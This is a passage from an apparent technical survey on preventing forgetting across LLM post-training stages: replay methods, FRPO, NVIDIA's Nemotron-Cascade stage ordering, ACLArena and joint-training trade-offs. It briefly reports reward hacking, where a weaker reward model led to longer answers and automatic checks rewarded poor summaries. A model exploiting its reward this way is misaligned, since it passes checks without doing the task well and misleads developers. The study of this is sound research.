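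Restarts are most promising when one set of weights can fit both the easy and the hard examples. In the two-weight model from the background section, repeating tasks A and B halved the error on A. The one-weight example has no such solution, and a second easy-to-hard pass moves its weight from 1.7 to 1.87, which raises the easy loss from 0.245 to 0.378 and lowers the hard loss from 0.18 to 0.034. Every pass ends on hard examples, so repetition alone does not guarantee that performance on the easy ones recovers.

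### Replaying earlier preferences

When the tasks are separate sets of human preferences, a developer may be able to keep only a small part of each old dataset. Replaying the same few pairs with DPO carries a risk of overfitting, because DPO keeps widening the gap between the two answers each time it trains on them. *COPR* (2024) avoids this with fixed targets. For each prompt $x$ with several ranked answers, it calculates how the model should divide its probability among them:

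$$P^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

The reward $r$ depends only on an answer's rank. With two answers, the preferred one gets 0.5 and the other gets −0.5. If the old model gave both answers equal probability and $\beta = 1$, the target probabilities are 73% and 27%. Once the model reaches these targets, replaying the pair no longer changes the model.

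During later tasks, the method is designed to keep the model at least as close to the old targets as it was when the new stage began. If the model drifts further, the weight on the old targets rises automatically.

The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model first on helpful and harmless answers, then on summaries of Reddit posts, and finally on positive continuations of film reviews. The first two tasks used human comparisons. Separate scoring models rated new answers to test prompts, and the table shows the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

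| Old data kept for replay | Average backward transfer | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.1 | 76.4 |
| 2% | −2.2 | 77.8 |
| 5% | −2.9 | 77.4 |
| 10% | −1.9 | 78.4 |

Doubling the share from 1% to 2% nearly halved the loss, but increasing it to 10% helped little more. The order of the tasks mattered more than the share. With 5% of the old data, average backward transfer ranged from −4.9 to −0.6 across four orders, so replay does not remove the need to choose a good order.

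*COPR* also compares its method with DPO plus 5% replay. DPO with replay forgot slightly less, at −2.4 points against −2.9, but its final average was lower, at 75.8 against 77.4. The method's main advantage was therefore better learning of the tasks. Its constraint on old preferences also helped, since removing it lowered backward transfer to −5.4 and the final average to 70.0.

The same experiment tested EWC on models that imitated only the preferred answers. EWC reduced the average loss from 4.3 points to 1.3 and raised the final average from 72.0 to 73.6. This is a larger benefit than ordinary EWC gave on the maths levels, although it again comes from imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

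### Bringing back solved problems

When answers can be checked automatically, a developer can concentrate rehearsal on problems that the model has solved before and may be forgetting. Qin and colleagues do this with a method called ReMind. When all eight of the model's answers to a prompt are correct, the prompt has a 25% chance of joining a queue. Every fifth training step, prompts from the front of the queue replace a tenth of the batch, and the model answers them again. Prompts that are still fully solved leave the queue. Those with any wrong answer contribute to the update and go to the back of the queue.

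With 256 prompts per batch, a review covers about 25 of them. If performance has dropped on about a fifth of these, as Qin and colleagues observed, roughly five provide a training signal. The reviewed prompts make up 2% of all training prompts, and reviewing them took 3% of the total running time.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems that combine images and text. The table gives its average score on eight benchmarks.

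| Review during GRPO training | Share of prompts | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60.3 |
| Queue | 1% | 63.0 |
| Queue | 2% | 64.1 |
| Queue | 4% | 63.2 |
| Queue | 10% | 62.8 |
| Random earlier prompts | 2% | 62.9 |
| Random solved prompts | 2% | 62.4 |

Returning random earlier prompts produced 2.7 of the 3.8 points gained, so tracking which problems the model had gotten worse at added only about one point. Three more runs with the 2% queue scored almost the same, at 64.2%. However, the result without review comes from a single reference run, so chance may have made the overall gain look larger or smaller than it is.

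Other measurements support the explanation that review prevents forgetting. By the end of training, each model had solved about 500 of the 700 validation problems at least once. The model without review was now getting about 190 of those wrong, compared with 155 for the model with review. The largest improvement came on problems that the starting model solved sometimes, but less than half the time.

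Qin and colleagues also compared reviewing the same solved prompts immediately with reviewing them after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. Retention was best with immediate review and worsened as the delay grew. A second full pass through the data was less effective than review. Ordinary GRPO scored 49.7% on the validation problems after two passes, while ReMind scored 53.9% after one.

Review did not prevent all forgetting. Of the problems that left the queue in the first 200 steps, 11.5% later failed a stricter test of sixteen answers, compared with 15.3% of the same problems without review. Returning all of these problems to the queue did not help within the same budget, probably because most were still solved and took up places needed for other problems.

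The maths stage of *Nemotron-Cascade* uses a simpler rule. It filters out problems that the model always solves or never solves, but lets 1% of the solved problems and 10% of the unsolved ones return. The higher rate for unsolved problems gives the model another chance at those it may now be able to solve. If the choice is random, each solved problem has only a 1% chance of returning each time, which is too low to protect individual problems. But out of 10,000 solved problems, 100 would return, which is enough to reveal widespread forgetting.

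### An experiment that favoured hard-to-easy

The opposite order might protect earlier tasks without rehearsal. In *GRID*, Tiwari, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained models on fifteen labelled language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or answering questions about a passage. They froze the language model's weights and, for each task, trained a soft prompt, which is a short sequence of vectors placed before the input. As they added tasks, they kept the earlier prompts or merged them. The test inputs did not indicate which task's prompt to use.

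The paper introducing the GRID method reports that hard-to-easy training consistently caused the least forgetting, but its scores are more mixed. With GRID, hard-to-easy training caused less forgetting than easy-to-hard in seven of nine models, the same amount in one and more in another. With ProgPrompt, an older method that keeps every prompt, it caused more forgetting in all nine. Averaged over the six smaller models, on a scale from 0 to 1, switching from easy-to-hard to hard-to-easy reduced forgetting from 0.31 to 0.29 with GRID and increased it from 0.59 to 0.62 with ProgPrompt.

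The difference may have little to do with difficulty. The hard-to-easy sequence ends with four similar tasks on the sentiment of reviews, while the easy-to-hard sequence ends with tasks that test different kinds of reasoning. Much of the forgetting also came from models answering with labels from the wrong task. GRID restricts the model to labels valid for the current task, and without this restriction the loss in one model almost doubled.

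Applying this result to preference training would be risky because that training changes the language model's weights and has no fixed labels. But the experiment does show that ordering tasks from easy to hard is not always safer, so a developer could test both orders before using compute for rehearsal.

### Preparing a model for later training

Rehearsal and weight penalties only work if whoever runs the later training stage uses them. The organisation that first trained the model may be unable to control this, especially if it releases the weights. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the earlier stage so that ordinary training afterwards causes less forgetting.

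Their method, FRPO, considers every model $Q$ that later training might produce within a limited distance of the current model $\pi$, and tries to make the worst of them score well:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\;\mathbb{E}_x[\mathbb{D}_{KL}(Q\|\pi)]\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The usual KL penalty still applies. Training against every possible $Q$ would be impractical, but the inner minimum has a known solution. For a fixed sensitivity $\lambda$, it turns the reward for a prompt into

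$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

A small $\lambda$ gives bad answers much more weight. As $\lambda$ grows, the expression approaches the ordinary average reward, and for large finite $\lambda$ it is roughly that average minus $1/(2\lambda)$ times the reward's variance.

A model that gives an answer worth 1 in 90% of cases and an answer worth 0 in the rest has an average reward of 0.9. Later training could raise the share of bad answers to 30% with a KL divergence of only about 0.15, which would lower the average to 0.7. A model whose answers are always worth 0.85 has a lower average now but no bad answers for later training to make more common. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first model scores 0.45 under the new objective and the second scores 0.85, so training favours the second. With $\lambda = 2$, the first model scores 0.87, so training favours the first.

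Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with automatic checks, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 code examples, using LoRA and three seeds. The table shows percentage accuracy on a maths test (MATH500) and a coding test (MBPP+).

| Maths training | Maths before coding stage | Maths after coding stage | Coding after coding stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
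| FRPO, $\lambda=10$ | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, $\lambda=2$ | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

The best setting reduced the loss in maths from about 31 points to under 9 without making the model worse at coding. A lower learning rate in the coding stage might also have removed some of GRPO's loss, as it did in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues. FRPO would still be useful when the original developer cannot choose that rate.

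They also trained Mistral and Qwen models with separate scores for safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. After fine-tuning on general instructions or school maths, the FRPO models still refused a larger share of harmful requests than the GRPO models, without having learned less in the later stage. For example, after fine-tuning on school maths, the Mistral model scored 56.2% on that subject with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. When the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, a smaller $\lambda$ preserved more safety but slightly reduced the gain in helpfulness.

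The best $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the reward. Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate it as the standard deviation of the reward divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the KL divergence per token caused by later training. In the safety experiments, the standard deviation was about 0.07 and $\rho$ was mostly between 0.02 and 0.3. The formula gives a $\lambda$ between 0.09 and 0.35, and the researchers used 0.2. The maths rewards varied far more, so a value of 2 worked better there. Beyond a divergence of about 0.3, the models' helpfulness collapsed, so the method offers no protection against very aggressive fine-tuning.

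### Choosing a share and counting the cost

A rehearsal share can mean the fraction of old data a developer keeps or the fraction of each batch drawn from that data. In the experiment with three preference tasks, keeping 2% of the first dataset meant storing about 700 of its 35,200 examples, which the model could train on many times. In ReMind, rehearsed prompts make up 2% of the prompts used in training. A model may overfit if a small store fills a large part of every batch, and it may still forget earlier tasks if it rarely trains on examples from a large store.

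When automatic checks can identify solved problems, reserving about 2% of the training prompts for reviewing them is a sensible starting point. For stored preference pairs, the evidence supports keeping at least 2% of the old data and trying 10% if storage permits. The developer can increase either share if scores on earlier tasks keep falling after a review. If the model still solves nearly every reviewed prompt, replacing some of those prompts with new material would be more useful.

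The replayed data should cover all earlier tasks, because a training stage can damage skills learned several stages earlier. It should also include preference pairs on which the model has a large margin, since those lost the most when Bhandari and colleagues trained harmlessness after helpfulness. When a program or reward model can score new answers, it is better to replay prompts than old answers, because this keeps the data on-policy.

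If rehearsal takes up 10% of the prompts, the new task gets a tenth fewer, or the stage has to run about 11% longer to make up for them. In ReMind, a 2% share caused no visible loss, and the model solved as many problems at some point in training as it did without review.

EWC leaves the batch free for new material, but it must store an old value and a Fisher value for every weight it protects. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per number, this takes about 28 gigabytes of memory. With LoRA, EWC stores these values only for the small trained matrices. How much EWC limits new learning depends on $\lambda$, so a developer should test several values and compare scores on both the new and old tasks.

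Restarts need no extra memory, but they only work with several passes through the data, and each pass moves the model further from its starting point. FRPO adds no computation to GRPO and leaves later training unchanged, but a cautious setting can lose some reward in the first stage. In the maths experiment, the smallest $\lambda$ lowered accuracy by 1.4 points before the coding stage began.

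## Ordering the stages of a full training pipeline

A full pipeline can have five or more stages of reinforcement learning, each with its own reward. NVIDIA published the test scores measured after each stage of one such pipeline, then swapped two stages in the next version. The scores show that a later stage can reverse a large drop in scores. The swap suggests that the best place for RLHF depends on how long that stage runs and where its reward comes from, so developers will probably need to revise the order when the model, data or rewards change.

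### Nemotron-Cascade, stage by stage

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on a broad mixture of chat, maths, science, coding and tool use. Five stages of reinforcement learning followed, all using GRPO without a KL penalty:

1. RLHF, with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. It learned from 82,000 preference pairs, over half of them human comparisons and the rest synthetic.
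2. Instruction following, with automatic checks of explicit constraints such as a word limit.
3. Maths, with automatic checks of the final answer.
4. Coding, with unit tests.
5. Software engineering, in which a language model judged how closely a proposed repair matched a human programmer's.

The table tracks the percentage scores of the 8-billion-parameter "thinking" model, which always reasons at length before it answers. IFEval automatically checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and ArenaHard uses an AI judge to compare different answers to the same open-ended request. AIME25 is a maths competition, LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software.

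| After this stage | IFEval | ArenaHard | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.3 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| RLHF | 45.5 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | 83.3 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Maths | 84.7 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Coding | 83.1 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
| Software engineering | 83.7 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

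RLHF caused by far the largest loss, cutting the IFEval score by 20.8 points. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. Some RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, and the reward model gave higher scores for qualities that people like, even where these conflicted with a strict constraint. For example, if a user asks for a summary of under 100 words, the reward model may score a richer 150-word summary higher. Instruction training then raised the IFEval score by 37.8 points, to well above its level before RLHF, and each later stage changed it by less than two points.

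The ArenaHard score rose by 18.2 points after RLHF, then fell by 3.6 during instruction training and another 2.3 during maths training. These small losses added up, and the last two stages recovered only 1.8 points, leaving the final score 4.1 points below its peak but 14.1 above the supervised model's. On GPQA, a test of 198 science questions, the score fell from 67.3% to 63.8% over the same instruction and maths stages, then rose to 67.7% after coding training, although changes of that size on so few questions could be noise.

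Average backward transfer for this pipeline is only −0.5 points when each of the first four stages is measured by its closest test. This average excludes the 20.8-point loss on IFEval because it happened before the instruction stage, so developers should also compare each checkpoint with the supervised model.

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the small changes after the maths and coding stages to noise in the tests and the choice of checkpoint. Results from their other two models suggest some of the changes are real. In all three models, maths training lowered the ArenaHard score and raised the IFEval score, and coding training did the reverse. If a change were just noise, it would go in the same direction in all three models only a quarter of the time.

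NVIDIA also released a checkpoint from every training stage of a related 8-billion-parameter model. *Coopshift* (2026) tested seven of these checkpoints, from the pretrained model to the finished one, on games that measure cooperation. Other researchers can also use the checkpoints to look for losses that the original tests did not cover.

### Why RLHF came first

Wang and colleagues ordered the stages from general to specialised so that broad changes in behaviour would not overwrite specialised skills learned earlier. In an early study, they had tried the reverse order, with maths and coding before RLHF and instruction following. They came to prefer starting maths training from a model that had already been through RLHF, because it began with a higher score and needed fewer steps.

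RLHF helped because it made the model less verbose and repetitive. Small supervised models often reasoned for too long, leaving 15% to 20% of their attempts at AIME problems unfinished at the 32,000-token limit. Shorter reasoning let the model finish more attempts. The LiveCodeBench score rose by 10.6 points after RLHF, more than after the coding stage, although the RLHF prompts contained no maths or competitive programming.

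This benefit to later learning is separate from protecting earlier skills. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that developers should judge a stage partly by how well it prepares the model for the next one. In its experiments, reinforcement learning with automatic checks could produce a much stronger model that then got worse when researchers distilled a teacher model into it. Test scores taken right after a stage would not reveal that problem.

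The position of instruction following mattered less for maths, since starting the maths stage directly from the RLHF model gave very similar results. Instruction training shortened the model's reasoning and lowered its entropy, which slightly hurt several reasoning scores. The maths and coding stages then sampled answers at a higher temperature (with more randomness), which brought the entropy back to normal. Placing instruction following before these stages therefore meant they could undo its side effects.

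The argument that general training must come before specialised training is weaker. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last in Amazon's pipeline, and scores on the maths and instruction tests they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points during that stage. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) also describes a pipeline that trains reasoning first and leaves chat, style and instruction following to a final stage. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), another NVIDIA pipeline, RLHF follows a large joint stage and a separate software engineering stage. None of these reports compares its order with the alternative on the same model, but they show that late RLHF need not destroy specialised skills.

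### Changing the prompts or the reward

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA limited some of the damage without moving any stage. They removed maths and competitive programming prompts from RLHF and left those subjects to the later stages. In early experiments, leaving maths prompts in the RLHF data had lowered the AIME25 score by about 2%. The reward model judges mathematical answers less reliably than an automatic check does, so it can reward a well-presented mistake. The evidence is thin, since a 2% drop is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, but removing the prompts has little downside.

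Amazon's results support the same conclusion. When Chang and colleagues ran RLHF on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts, coding and instruction following deteriorated noticeably. They then removed prompts whose stored answers were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate. They also tried HelpSteer3, which has more varied and complex prompts, but the reward model could not score the answers consistently, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. In both pipelines, the prompts that caused trouble had unreliable rewards.

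Instruction training had a different fault. An automatic check that a summary has fewer than 300 words gives full marks to a bad summary of 200 words. When Wang and colleagues used such checks alone, the answers became worse by human standards. For the thinking models, they therefore combined the check with the reward model from the RLHF stage:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(\hat{R}_i) & \text{if the answer passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

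Here $\hat{R}_i$ is the reward model's score for the answer, measured in standard deviations from the average of its group, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An answer that passes gets about 1.73 if it is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below. An answer that fails gets zero, however well written it is. This reward therefore trains the model to satisfy the constraint while still writing well.

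Wang and colleagues took another approach with their unified model, which can answer with or without long reasoning. They applied RLHF in both modes but trained instruction following only without long reasoning, because they thought the model was less likely to pass the check with a poor answer in that mode. The ArenaHard score fell by 2.1 points during this stage, compared with 3.6 for the 8-billion-parameter thinking model with the combined reward. They report no scores for training with the check alone, so the size of either improvement over it is unknown.

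The quality of the reward model matters too. In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, RLHF with the 72-billion-parameter reward model gave an AIME25 score about 3% higher than RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller reward model also led to longer answers, a common sign that a model is exploiting its reward. A developer who sees performance drop after RLHF could therefore blame the order of the stages when the cause is the reward model.

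### The reversal in Nemotron-Cascade 2

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved instruction following to the front of NVIDIA's pipeline. A mixed stage of science questions, tool use and structured output followed, then distillation, then RLHF. The pipeline ended with training on long documents, coding and software engineering, and had no separate maths stage.

They moved instruction-following training before RLHF because it could still lower human preference scores, while their new RLHF stage had a negligible effect on instruction following. RLHF could then restore those scores without undoing the instruction training. On IFBench, which uses less familiar constraints than IFEval, the model scored 83.1% after instruction training and 82.9% at the end of the pipeline.

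Wang and colleagues had tried putting instruction following before RLHF in the first version and found the results much worse. The two findings are compatible because both follow from comparing how much each stage damages the skill the other trains. In the first version, RLHF cut IFEval scores by about 21 points, while instruction training cut ArenaHard scores by only about 4, so putting RLHF first risked the smaller loss. In the second version, RLHF barely affected instruction following, so putting it later was less risky. Omni-Thinker makes the same pairwise comparison with its transfer table. However, the 21-point drop was measured on a model that had not yet had instruction training, so the loss in the reverse order might have been larger or smaller.

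The comparison between the versions is not a controlled test of order, because almost everything else changed as well:

| | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3, with 8 or 14 billion parameters | Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time |
| Supervised data | Chat, reasoning, tool use and simple software repair | Larger and newer sets, with more tasks for agents |
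| Source of the RLHF reward | One score per answer from a 72-billion-parameter model | Comparisons between pairs of answers by a 235-billion-parameter model that reasons first |
| Length of RLHF | About 800 steps | About 30 steps |
| KL penalty in RLHF | None | Coefficient of 0.03 |
| Reward for instruction following | Automatic checks, plus the reward model for thinking models | Automatic checks only |
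| Stages between the two | None | Mixed tasks and distillation |

The length of RLHF may explain much of the difference. Both versions used 128 prompts per step, so the first trained on about 102,000 prompts during RLHF, counting repeats, and the second on about 3,800. A short stage with a KL penalty can do far less damage to instruction following. The second version's RLHF could be short partly because one of the teachers in the distillation stage had already been through RLHF, so the model had already learned some of these preferences.

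The answering mode may also have caused the poor result that Wang and colleagues attributed to reversing the order. They report that result for the unified model, which used both modes, with and without long reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that RLHF in both modes reduced instruction following so much that the pipeline could not fully recover the earlier gains, so they trained only with reasoning.

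Training one model four times, with either the long or the short RLHF stage placed before or after instruction following, would separate these effects. If the short stage did little damage in either position, a developer could choose the order for convenience. Amazon's results fit this possibility. The released model had been through only 29 iterations of RLHF, and its IFBench score was 80.0% before that stage and 80.7% after it.

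Yang and colleagues conclude that no single order suits every model. They recommend looking for the order with the least interference between domains that still gives the most important domains enough training. The advice is reasonable, but they publish no scores for the orders they rejected, so other developers have to measure the interference themselves.

### Larger losses in ACLArena

Not every pipeline has losses as small as NVIDIA's. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model on four tasks in a fixed order: maths, web-style search over Wikipedia, customer service for an online shop, and instruction following. All the rewards came from automatic checks. In customer service, for example, a program compared the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the correct result.

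Maths and instruction following used reinforcement learning alone. Search and customer service began with supervised fine-tuning, because the base model did not know how to call the tools. The scores, in percent, were:

| After this stage | Maths (AIME26) | Search (Natural Questions) | Customer service (retail) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
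| Maths | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Average backward transfer is −10.6 points, compared with −0.5 in the NVIDIA pipeline. Most of the loss came from the customer service stage, which lowered maths by 17 points and search by almost 31. The instruction stage then restored 4 points in maths and 19 in search, even though it included no search training, but it lowered customer service by 4 points.

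The recovery suggests that the model had not lost all of the underlying skill. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 79.2% to 67.3% after customer service training, then rose to 79.5% after instruction training. Instruction training teaches rules about the form of an answer, so it is very unlikely to have retaught the model that much general knowledge. Customer service training had probably changed how the model responded to questions, and instruction training partly corrected this.

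To see where the changes happened, the researchers took answers written by the maths model and asked each later checkpoint to predict every token in them. They recorded how often the checkpoint's first choice matched the maths model's. On the roughly 5% of tokens in AIME answers where the maths model had been uncertain, the agreement was:

| Checkpoint | Agreement with the maths model (%) |
|---|---|
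| After supervised search training | 73.8 |
| After reinforcement learning on search | 73.8 |
| After supervised customer service training | 67.2 |
| After reinforcement learning on customer service | 67.2 |
| After instruction following | 66.8 |

Almost all of the change came from the two supervised steps. Supervised training also moved the weights three to seven times as far as reinforcement learning did. Agreement does not translate directly into test scores, though. Instruction training lowered agreement slightly while improving maths, and supervised search training changed many predictions, yet the stage that included it lowered maths scores by only 2.5 points. When a stage causes a large loss, a supervised step may be the cause, but not every supervised step leads to such a loss.

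The NVIDIA and Amazon pipelines do most of their supervised training at the start, in one mixture that includes tool use, so the models have fewer new formats to learn during reinforcement learning. This may be why those models forgot less, although the pipelines being compared also used different models and tests. When a new tool requires supervised examples, adding them to the opening mixture seems safer than inserting a supervised stage halfway through.

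The study tested only one order, so it cannot show whether another would have done better. Its single-task models show that a better order would be hard to predict. Customer service training raised the base model's search score by 6 points, but lowered the score by almost 31 points when it followed search training. Instruction training lowered the base model's maths score to zero, but improved maths when it came at the end of the sequence. The sequence allows six such comparisons of a later task's effect on an earlier one, and in four of them the effect on the base model was in the opposite direction. Transfer measured from a base model was also a poor predictor of later effects in the experiments that tried every order of maths, science and logic.

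*ACLArena* also describes a final stage of safety training before release but reports no scores from it, so its effect on the four abilities is unknown. The loss could be large, as it was for the Llama model that Sun and colleagues trained on safety pairs. A developer who ends with safety training should repeat every earlier test afterwards.

### Revising an order after a regression

If a score drops after a stage, it makes sense to try changes that require less retraining before reordering the stages. Moving a stage means repeating every stage from the earliest changed position onwards.

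1. Confirm the loss. Test the checkpoints from before and after the stage again, with the same settings and several answers per question. Chang and colleagues report GPQA scores of 71.1% and 73.4% for the same checkpoint in two evaluations, and two tests of one checkpoint on AIME25 differed by 4.6 points. Also make sure that more than the answer format has changed.

2. Check whether the next stages repair it. A short trial of the following stage is enough to see which way the score is moving. The IFEval loss in Nemotron-Cascade needed no change of order, because instruction training came next. If the damaged ability has no later stage of its own, continue to the next step.

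3. Find the part of the stage that causes the loss. Test saved checkpoints from within the stage, and test between its supervised and reinforcement learning steps. If the loss appears in a supervised step, try a lower learning rate. If it grows slowly during RLHF, try stopping earlier or adding a KL penalty.

4. Remove overlapping prompts if the new stage trains on the same kind of request as the damaged ability but scores it less reliably. Maths prompts in RLHF are the clearest example. Keep a prompt if it is the only material that still exercises the older skill and its reward is sound.

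5. Change the reward if the model earns high scores by giving up something an earlier stage taught. The sign is a rising training reward alongside worse answers on the earlier test. Adding the earlier reward, as NVIDIA did for instruction following, lets the model earn more by doing both. The combination needs its own test, because a weak reward model can introduce new errors.

6. Move the stage if the damage is much greater in one direction than in the other. Train each of the two stages briefly from a checkpoint that has already learned the other task, and put the more damaging one first. Check that the stage moved later does not prepare the model for the one moved earlier. Amazon kept reasoning before instruction following partly because instruction training gained more from that starting point.

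7. Merge stages if their tasks do not harm each other and take similar amounts of time to run. Yang and colleagues combined science questions, tool use and structured output after finding no losses on their tests. They kept long-document training separate because adding other domains to that stage hurt unrelated scores. *Nemotron 3 Super* uses a joint stage for most tasks to prevent regressions, but trains software engineering separately because its answers take much longer to generate.

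8. Run the rest of the pipeline again and test every ability, including those that had not declined. Keep the new order only if the gain exceeds the variation between repeated runs and no essential ability falls below a limit set in advance.

Suppose a five-stage pipeline ends with coding and then RLHF, and RLHF lowers the coding score by eight points. The developer can first remove programming prompts from RLHF, which requires rerunning only that stage. If coding still falls by six points, the developer can swap the last two stages, which requires rerunning both. But if the preference score then ends up seven points lower, the swap has only moved the loss to another ability. The developer should next try a joint stage with both rewards, provided that slow code tests do not delay the chat prompts.

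It helps to change one thing at a time. A developer who shortens RLHF, replaces its reward model and moves it to a different point in the pipeline, all in the same run, may get a better model but won't know which change to keep when the next base model arrives. Developers who save the checkpoint, prompts and reward settings from every stage can start a new trial just before the stage where performance regressed, instead of at the beginning.

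## Choosing between sequence, mixture and separate specialists

Changing the order of stages only helps if the tasks need separate stages. A developer can instead train on every task at once, change the mixture during training, or train one specialist per task and combine them into a single model. In most controlled comparisons, joint training beats a sequence with an unoptimised order and comes close to one with an optimised order. Distilling specialists tends to score slightly higher still, but takes more compute in total.

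### Four designs and their costs

| Design | Stability | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | Depends on the order, since nothing maintains a finished task | One task at a time | One run, plus any runs needed to choose the order |
| Joint training | Every task stays in training, but tasks can interfere within a batch | All tasks throughout, each with a share of the batch | One run with one set of settings |
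| Mixture with changing proportions | Like joint training, unless a task's share falls close to zero | Follows a measured signal and can narrow to one task | One run, plus the measurement |
| Specialists, then merging or distillation | Specialists cannot damage one another, but combining them can lose skills | Only abilities that have a specialist | One run per task, plus any distillation |

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares joint training with training five specialists and distilling them into one model. Both methods used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and automatically checked tasks in maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. Training and distilling the specialists took about 17,200 GPU hours, while joint training took 10,100. Average scores over nine benchmarks were almost the same, at 61.6% for distillation and 61.2% for joint training. When the specialists trained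 for only 200 steps each, matching the joint run's total of 1,000, joint training led by 4.15 points.

Joint training is less efficient when tasks take very different amounts of time. In the same experiment, 400 steps of coding used 6,404 GPU hours and 400 steps of science used 1,141. A joint step used about a fifth more GPU time than the same mixture of prompts would have used in separate runs, perhaps because quick science answers had to wait for slow code tests.

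### Interference inside a batch

Joint training prevents a task from disappearing, but the tasks still share the same weights. Suppose a batch gives task $d$ the weight $\lambda_d$, and $g_d$ is the gradient of that task's loss. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, approximate the effect of one step of size $\eta$ on the loss of task $e$ as

$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta\Big[\lambda_e\|g_e\|^2 + \sum_{d\neq e}\lambda_d\,(g_e\cdot g_d)\Big]$$

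The first term is the progress on task $e$ from its own data. Each inner product $g_e\cdot g_d$ adds the effect of another task $d$, which reduces progress on task $e$ when the product is negative.

The two-weight model from the background section shows how a joint step can make one task worse. With both weights at 0.5, the gradient is (−1, −1) for task A and (0.5, 0) for task B, so their inner product is −0.5. A step along the average of the two gradients changes A's loss by about $-0.75\eta$ and B's by about $+0.125\eta$. B's loss rises because A's gradient is larger. But joint training ends at (0, 2), which solves both tasks, so a negative inner product at one step does not mean that the tasks are incompatible.

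A positive inner product does not guarantee safety either. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a maths update and then a chat update, and measured how much the chat update damaged maths. In nine of 16 trials, the maths and chat gradients had a positive inner product when measured at the same weights, yet some of those trials still showed substantial damage. The formula misses this damage because the chat update starts from weights that the maths update has already changed.

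They therefore compare what two consecutive updates do to the model's answers. Let $u_i$ be the change that the first update makes to the log-probability of token $i$, and $d_i$ the change that the second makes:

$$\Gamma = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\,d_i$$

A positive $\Gamma$ means that the second update partly reverses the first. If the first lowers a token's log-probability by 0.20 and the second raises it by 0.15, only a quarter of the original change remains. A version of this measure that counts only tokens whose log-probability fell and then rose correlated at 0.40 with damage to maths. Two measures based on gradients at a single point had correlations of −0.19 and −0.22.

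The advantage is smaller than it appears from these figures. If the gradient measures are ordinary cosines, we should expect a negative correlation, because gradients that agree should do less damage. The useful comparison is then between 0.40 and about 0.20. The 95% interval for 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.69.

The training method built on this idea gives one domain extra weight at each step and, within that domain, discourages the model from raising the probability of tokens that the previous step made less likely. Lin and colleagues tested it on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with maths, coding, instruction following and chat. Ordinary joint GRPO raised the maths score by 3 points and chat by 5 but lowered coding by 7, so the average over the four domains rose only from 42.8 to 43.0 out of 100. The new method averaged 48.2 and the best alternative 45.6. On an 8-billion-parameter model,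 however, GRPO with a small KL penalty scored 37.0, close to the new method's 37.4, so a developer whose joint run shows interference should probably try the penalty first.

### Letting the mixture change

A fixed mixture may spend too much on a task that the model has mastered or that helps no other task. *Transferability for General Reasoning* adjusts the mixture with a method called Transfer-Aware Curriculum (TAC). It treats the choice of domain as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best. Each domain is one arm. At every step the method picks a domain, trains on 64 of its prompts with GRPO, and gives the domain a score:

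$$S = \beta\,\hat{L} + (1-\beta)\,T$$

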